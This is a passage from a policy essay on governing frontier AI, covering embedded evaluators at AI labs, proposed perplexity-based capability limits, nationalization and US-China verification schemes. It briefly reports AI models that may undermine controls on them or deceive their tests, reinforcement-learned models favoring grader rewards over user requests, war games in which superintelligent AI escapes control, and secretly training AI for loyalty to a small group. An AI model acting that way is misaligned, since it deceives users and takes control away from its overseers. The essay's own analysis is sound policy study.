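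METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The main limit of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was redaction. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, but readers still have to take its word for much of the assessment. Chinese officials probably would not accept that. They would want their own inspectors to see the evidence, and Anthropic would be even less willing to show it to them.

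Gyges had argued a month before the announcement that METR could not be a real check on Anthropic because it had too few staff, some of them were socially close to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could end its access at any time. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor the way Anthropic could dismiss METR. Congress could fix this by legally requiring access, but it would have to write most of the rules from scratch. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, or settled who should pay them.

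### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. On November 16 the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These agreements are more limited than what Anthropic offered METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception.

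*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that refusal publicly. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

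Apollo agreed, calling the access too narrow for a credible assessment, and its head of research complained that OpenAI had limited the work to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. The complaint counts in favor of the private arrangement, because the public learned within three weeks what the evaluators could not see. Evaluators inside a classified project could face prosecution for making the same complaint publicly.

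The government can take some credit for this openness. Anthropic's October announcement also cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Washington obtained that pledge without owning the companies. But the evaluators do not answer to any foreign government, and their reports cannot replace a treaty that gives other countries a right to inspect.

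### What the companies have proposed

Lehane's idea of an IAEA-like body that might include China resembles Aschenbrenner's plan in that the United States would use its lead to set up the arrangement, but private companies would hold that lead. The Cairo Review essay values the idea because it would let the American and Chinese governments discuss dangerous capabilities before their security agencies decided that only state control was safe. The essay warns that if every serious forum excludes China, Beijing will see American safety rules as another form of containment. But the proposal, as the essay describes it, does not specify what inspectors would examine or what OpenAI would have to give up.

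OpenAI's leaders were more specific in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged the industry to limit AI development, and on November 30 Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before each increase. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argue that people might not be able to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if it shared their values.

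The limits could rest partly on a measure called perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … , p_N to the N pieces that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is attractive as the basis for an international limit because it is a single number, and two governments could in principle test different models on the same text and compare the results.

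Perplexity would be a weak measure by itself. It captures only how well a model predicts text, which leaves out much of what makes a model useful or dangerous, such as its ability to carry out a long task. A lab could also change its score by choosing training text that is more or less like the test. And a perplexity limit might push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results and could make it more capable without improving its perplexity.

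In its November announcement, Apollo Research cites joint work with OpenAI showing that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favor what their grader rewards over what users ask for. A perplexity limit might therefore make models less trustworthy without making them less capable. Negotiators would need several measures, and probably direct checks on computing power as well.

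Still, OpenAI has released data on its models' perplexity over time, as Mowshowitz noted. A classified national project would have much more trouble releasing such data. But companies could not enforce a lasting limit without governments. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law, and nothing would stop a company from leaving the agreement. Chinese labs would also need Beijing's approval.

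### Commercial motives

Companies can benefit from international limits. A limit could protect the leading labs from being overtaken, reduce what they spend on racing each other, and prevent harsher laws. It would also bind foreign competitors. In 1986, American makers of ozone-depleting chemicals supported international limits, partly because they feared that the United States would otherwise regulate them while their foreign competitors went unregulated. Their support, though self-interested, helped produce the Montreal Protocol.

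But a company that expects to win has the most to lose from a limit, and investors who paid for a share of AGI may object. A company also risks little by proposing a limit it expects competitors to reject. Making a sacrifice before its competitors do would be better evidence of a company's sincerity. On December 4, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had delayed its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027. The delay may weaken Anthropic's position, although the company can resume training whenever it chooses.

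A government project would not have to satisfy investors, but officials would worry about military advantage and national prestige. Those concerns are probably harder to bargain over, because a government can pay a company for lost profits but has no obvious way to compensate a rival state for feeling less safe.

### Would leaders with this much power share it?

Hadshar and Davidson's strongest objection to a single Western AGI project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any one of several competing projects would, and fewer independent experts could expose its misconduct. Without competition, it would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would be left with weaker ones. It would also be closer to the president, who can follow one project more closely than several. Hadshar and Davidson worry that a small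 group could use the project to seize power permanently, perhaps by secretly training the AI to be loyal to the group.

The government could reduce the danger by requiring the project to license its models to many companies, be open about its capabilities and risks, and stay out of lobbying and the media. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be weaker than competition because officials could reverse them. They have not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become enormously powerful.

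A promise to share power with China would be even easier to abandon. American courts and voters might defend rules that protected Americans, but few would defend a foreign government's right to inspect or veto an American project.

Leaders might still share the benefits of AI without giving up control of it, as Eisenhower offered to do with nuclear material. Sharing control would mean giving up power. When American officials proposed this for nuclear technology in 1946, their plan let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process. Leaders would be most likely to share control if they feared losing control of the AI more than they feared their rivals. A president might also prefer international limits to leaving unchecked power to a successor from the other party.

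Private ownership does not solve this problem. If AI speeds up one company's research enough, that company could get far ahead of all its competitors, and METR's findings make this more plausible than it was in 2024. Its executives might be no more willing to share than a president would be. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leading company to accept outside oversight, sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. A government can impose such rules on a company, but no higher authority could impose them on a national project.

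They think good design matters more than the number of projects. They suggest, among other things, letting several companies continue but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. The United States could later open that body to foreign members, or have it enforce limits agreed with China, without handing over any lab.

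## Would it be better to seek an international arrangement first?

The US government could share frontier AI without taking it over first. It could bring allies into an AGI project from the start, or agree on limits with China while leaving development to private companies. Other countries could also pool resources and start their own project.

An early agreement with China looks better than nationalizing first, mainly because each side could verify the other's compliance before years of secret work and chip production make that harder. The US government would not have to take over its AI companies, but it would need far more power over them than it has now, and officials could use much of that power to race China instead. China might also refuse to make an agreement.

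### Allies from the first day

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI ends up governing the world without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide whose instructions the AI obeys. If that AI quickly became superintelligent, the board could disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a rival system. Forethought argues that if this could happen, governments should lead the project, because corporate boards were not designed to hold political power. It also argues that several democracies should share control, so that if one became authoritarian the others could resist.

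Forethought says only that this danger makes such a project more attractive, not that the project would be best overall. It also expects that if a private company came close to AGI, its government would take over in a hurry and without partners. The sudden June directive on Fable 5, which made no exception for allies, makes that easy to believe. But the risk of a hurried takeover is a reason to settle terms with allies in advance, which a government can do before it takes over anything.

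The members would have fixed, weighted votes. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If votes followed population, a country might gain power by creating digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, and members would have to renegotiate it after a set number of years.

The precedent for this is Intelsat, the international satellite organization. Its members signed interim terms in 1964 that gave the American company Comsat about 61 percent of the votes. The permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, capped any member at 40 percent. So a leading country has given up a majority on schedule. But the Americans still needed their partners when they renegotiated, because a satellite link needs a ground station at each end, while a country with superintelligence might not need its partners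 by then.

Forethought would give countries outside the project large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, partly to keep them from stealing the model's weights or attacking. It is reluctant to give authoritarian governments formal power, so China would get roughly what Aschenbrenner would offer it, and the same commitment problem would arise. If China rejected the assurances, the project would presumably go ahead and the race would continue. Member governments would also need control of the leading companies from the start, so this plan amounts to several countries nationalizing AI together.

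### Why an early deal would be easier to check

Most staff at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, tentatively share the ranking of options that Marsh sets out in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. An early US-China agreement to slow down comes first. Second is a race backed by the US government, in which it builds a lead of at least a year, sabotages uncooperative projects such as China's, and uses the lead for safety research. Races between private companies come last.

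Marsh writes that with a government-backed race "it's unclear how we exit", and sees four possibilities:

- The United States builds a decisive advantage that people control, and imposes its will on everyone else.
- It hands control to superhuman AIs sooner, although they may not share human goals.
- China realizes that one of these is coming and escalates, perhaps to a world war.
- The two countries make a deal later.

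People who want to nationalize first and share later hope for the last of these. Marsh expects a late deal to be harder to verify than an early one, because each country would have spent years making chips while treating the other as an enemy. Better algorithms would add to the difficulty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a secret site could train the same model three years later with one twenty-seventh of the computing.

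Another danger of waiting is that an agreement may come too late. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said his group had run about 100 war games. In a good number of them, the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a superintelligent AI had already escaped control. The games are weak evidence of what real governments would do, though it is plausible that leaders would wait for a disaster.

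The ranking puts a government-backed race above a private one, which gives some support to nationalization. Marsh expects at least one unsupervised lab to rush into building a superintelligence nobody can control, and doubts that a private race would alarm China much less than a government-backed one. But the private races in the ranking have little government oversight, much less than the private baseline used here, so the ranking does not show that nationalizing AI would be better than regulating it well.

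Marsh is also unsure whether the United States should strengthen its position before negotiating. If the United States wants a deal and China is stalling, a bigger American lead may persuade China to negotiate. If both are already inclined to agree, making the race safer for the United States may cause it to lose interest in a deal.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project turned its preference into a detailed scenario, *AI 2040*, which describes what the group thinks governments should do. The group calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the advice as slowing everything down.

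The companies stay in business and keep training models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, the two governments would

1. take joint control of the supply of new AI chips;
2. find the existing ones, of which the group thinks they could trace 98.5 percent;
3. move the chips to licensed data centers that the other country can inspect;
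4. set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together.

The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Each country would regulate its own companies, and frontier research would be public so that rival companies and foreign governments could spot a dangerous experiment. This arrangement is close to the opposite of a classified national project. In the scenario's alternative branches, negotiations fail because the United States will not let China check American compliance. A secret project would make that refusal more likely.

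Domestic regulation could be fairly ordinary. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares it to food regulation. Chip factories, their customers and data centers would register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. The comparison makes the plan sound milder than it is, because foreign governments would also inspect American facilities to decide whether they could call off an arms race, which is not a purpose of food inspections.

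Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the first step. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should probably regulate its own companies first, then ask China for a deal if China races ahead. For example, a law could require the companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training. He guesses that this would slow progress by a quarter to a half. He argues that China would slow down too, because it copies so much from American labs. That seems right while China is behind, but the effect would weaken as Chinese labs caught up and had less to copy.

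China might refuse a deal because it expects its position to improve with time. Kokotajlo expects China to change its mind if its leaders come to fear losing control of AI, or realize that a shortage of chips will keep them behind. He thinks the country that is behind generally has more reason to want a deal. The opposite is true in the model by Roussel and colleagues, but a pause in that model leaves the leader ahead, while Plan A lets other countries catch up. That difference makes Plan A more attractive to China, but it also makes it harder to persuade Washington to accept the plan.

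Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Chinese leaders could understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry of their own to a stronger one that exposes their research and loosens the Party's control. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, when the two countries disagree about a dangerous method, their presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. Kokotajlo replied that even this would be better than the present situation. He may be right, but governments would probably want to know how they would settle disputes before giving a rival power over their data centers.

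The plan's supporters put the chance of something like it happening at only 5 to 20 percent. *additional research for plan a*, by one of its designers, says the plan depends on the US government changing course. It also argues for starting as early as possible, because a hidden project would be much more dangerous once AI was already speeding up its own development.

### Stopping first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, wants to halt its development. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that many to train. People could keep using existing models. Anyone who owns more than 16 top-end chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in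 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and admit as many other countries as possible. Every member would need strong domestic powers, because it would have to locate chips, let inspectors in and ban some research, including research that needs no large data center. This would be more intrusive than Plan A, although the companies could remain private.

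If a smaller country refused, the members would cut off its chips, impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt its work by other means. They could not do this if China or the United States refused, because the agreement depends on both. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and suggest starting with confidence-building measures.

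The proposal reverses Aschenbrenner's order. One possible condition for ending the halt is a cautious AI project that the whole world can monitor. Countries would then settle who controls superintelligence before anyone had it. The draft acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals can cooperate against a common threat, as the Soviet Union and the Western Allies did against Hitler and as China's Nationalists and Communists did against Japan. These examples are encouraging, but AI is also a prize that one of the rivals could hope to own, which Hitler was not. MIRI notes that such coalitions last only as long as the threat. The Allies won the war in 1945 and were quarreling over the Baruch Plan by 1946.

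### A project without the two leaders

Other countries could start an international arrangement without waiting for the United States or China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but too little to reach the frontier alone. These countries would share data centers, data and the cost of training, and give appointed managers enough freedom to act quickly.

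The partnership would need a lot of money and chips from the start. In October 2025, the clusters that Epoch AI had counted held the equivalent of about 1,079,000 top-end chips in the United States and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading computing cluster would cost more than $20 billion by 2028. They are more hopeful about talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But many of those 87 already work for American companies and might not go home.

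Governments would be building something new, so they would not have to take over existing companies. But they would buy most of their chips from American companies, so Washington could obstruct the project by restricting sales. China could also ignore the project.

The project would add another competitor, which is an obvious drawback if the aim is to slow a race. It could still help by giving its members something to bargain with. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else. After the Fable 5 directive, more governments may think the project is worthwhile despite its drawbacks.

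### Control for regulation and control for racing

| Arrangement | What it needs first | Control of companies at home | If China refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought | Agreement among several democracies | Enough to direct the project | The project continues without it |
| AI Futures Project | A US-China deal and a count of chips | Registration, inspection and limits | The US regulates alone or races |
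| Scher and colleagues | US and Chinese fear of superintelligence | Strict limits on training and research | No effective halt |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Shared money, chips and researchers | Little | The project continues without it |

Most verifiable agreements need some state control at home. A government can't promise to limit training runs if it doesn't know who is training. Kokotajlo gives the example of chips smuggled into China. The Chinese government might sincerely want a deal but be unable to prove it was complying, because it didn't know where those chips were.

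The real choice is therefore between control for regulation and control for racing. The first lets a government see what companies are doing and stop it, while the second lets it direct the work by pooling the companies' chips, deciding what they train and keeping the results secret. Only racing requires anything like a national project. Plan A and even MIRI's halt need powers closer to a drug regulator's, although much more intrusive.

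In practice the two overlap, because the same legal powers can serve either purpose.

| Power | Control for regulation | Control for racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A register of chips | Tells inspectors where to look | Tells officials which chips to requisition |
| Access to models before release | Lets officials test for dangers | Gives the armed forces first use |
| Security rules | Keep thieves from copying the weights | Keep foreign inspectors out |
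| Authority over training runs | Limits their size | Orders larger ones |

A rival could judge the purpose of Washington's AI rules by whether they bind the government's own projects and whether foreigners can verify compliance. By that standard, most of the powers Washington gained in 2026 could still serve either safety or military advantage. For example, the NSA's secret benchmark could become the basis of a safety rule or a way to pick the best cyberweapons.

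A government that took control of AI companies to regulate them could also end up using that control to race, much as the civilian Atomic Energy Commission ended up mass-producing bombs. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the scenario leaves out a government takeover of the companies, although an election campaign about AI would tempt candidates to promise one. Kokotajlo wants Congress or the Supreme Court to oversee the president's decisions about AI. That might stop a president from seizing control alone, but it wouldn't stop a president and Congress who both wanted to race.

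### Terms that could keep a national project open

The United States might start a national project anyway. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) advises such a project to keep the option to turn away from rapid development if it cannot proceed safely. The founding law could also try to keep sharing possible.

Allied seats on the governing board would give other countries a voice and some knowledge of the work. A treaty would protect the seats better than an executive agreement, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, as Carter did when he ended the defense treaty with Taiwan. A government could also keep the allies on the board but stop telling them anything important. The seats would be more useful if allied staff worked inside the data centers, where they would notice if they were being shut out.

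With an expiry date, the project would end unless Congress voted to continue it, but Congress tends to vote for renewal. Several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept extending them, and the last ones lapsed only in 2020. Renewal would be harder if it also needed the allies' consent. Even then, if the expiry date were several years away, the project might already be too powerful for anyone to close.

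The law could require the project to publish its safety research. This would help foreign scientists judge the dangers and work out what inspectors should look for. A later government could classify new work, and would have an excuse to do so whenever a safety method also made models more capable. But it could not take back what the project had already published, so early publication may be the hardest of these terms to undo.

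A stated trigger would set when the United States had to open talks or admit inspectors. Only America could judge whether Aschenbrenner's trigger, that America is clearly going to win, had been met. A training run above a certain size would be a better trigger, because outsiders could estimate the run's size from a site's chips and electricity use. Officials could still split one run into several, change the definition or classify the figures. Baruch's promise to stop making bombs once an "adequate" system was working had the same weakness. The remedy is to let someone outside the project decide whether the condition has been met.

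A physical limit would be harder to undo than a law. Plan A suggests new chips that stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code. It also suggests building new data centers where the rival could easily seize them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If an American project accepted these terms and then broke its promises, it would risk losing its new chips and data centers. Few presidents would accept that risk for a project meant to beat China, and even if one did, the government could still use older chips or look for a way around the codes.
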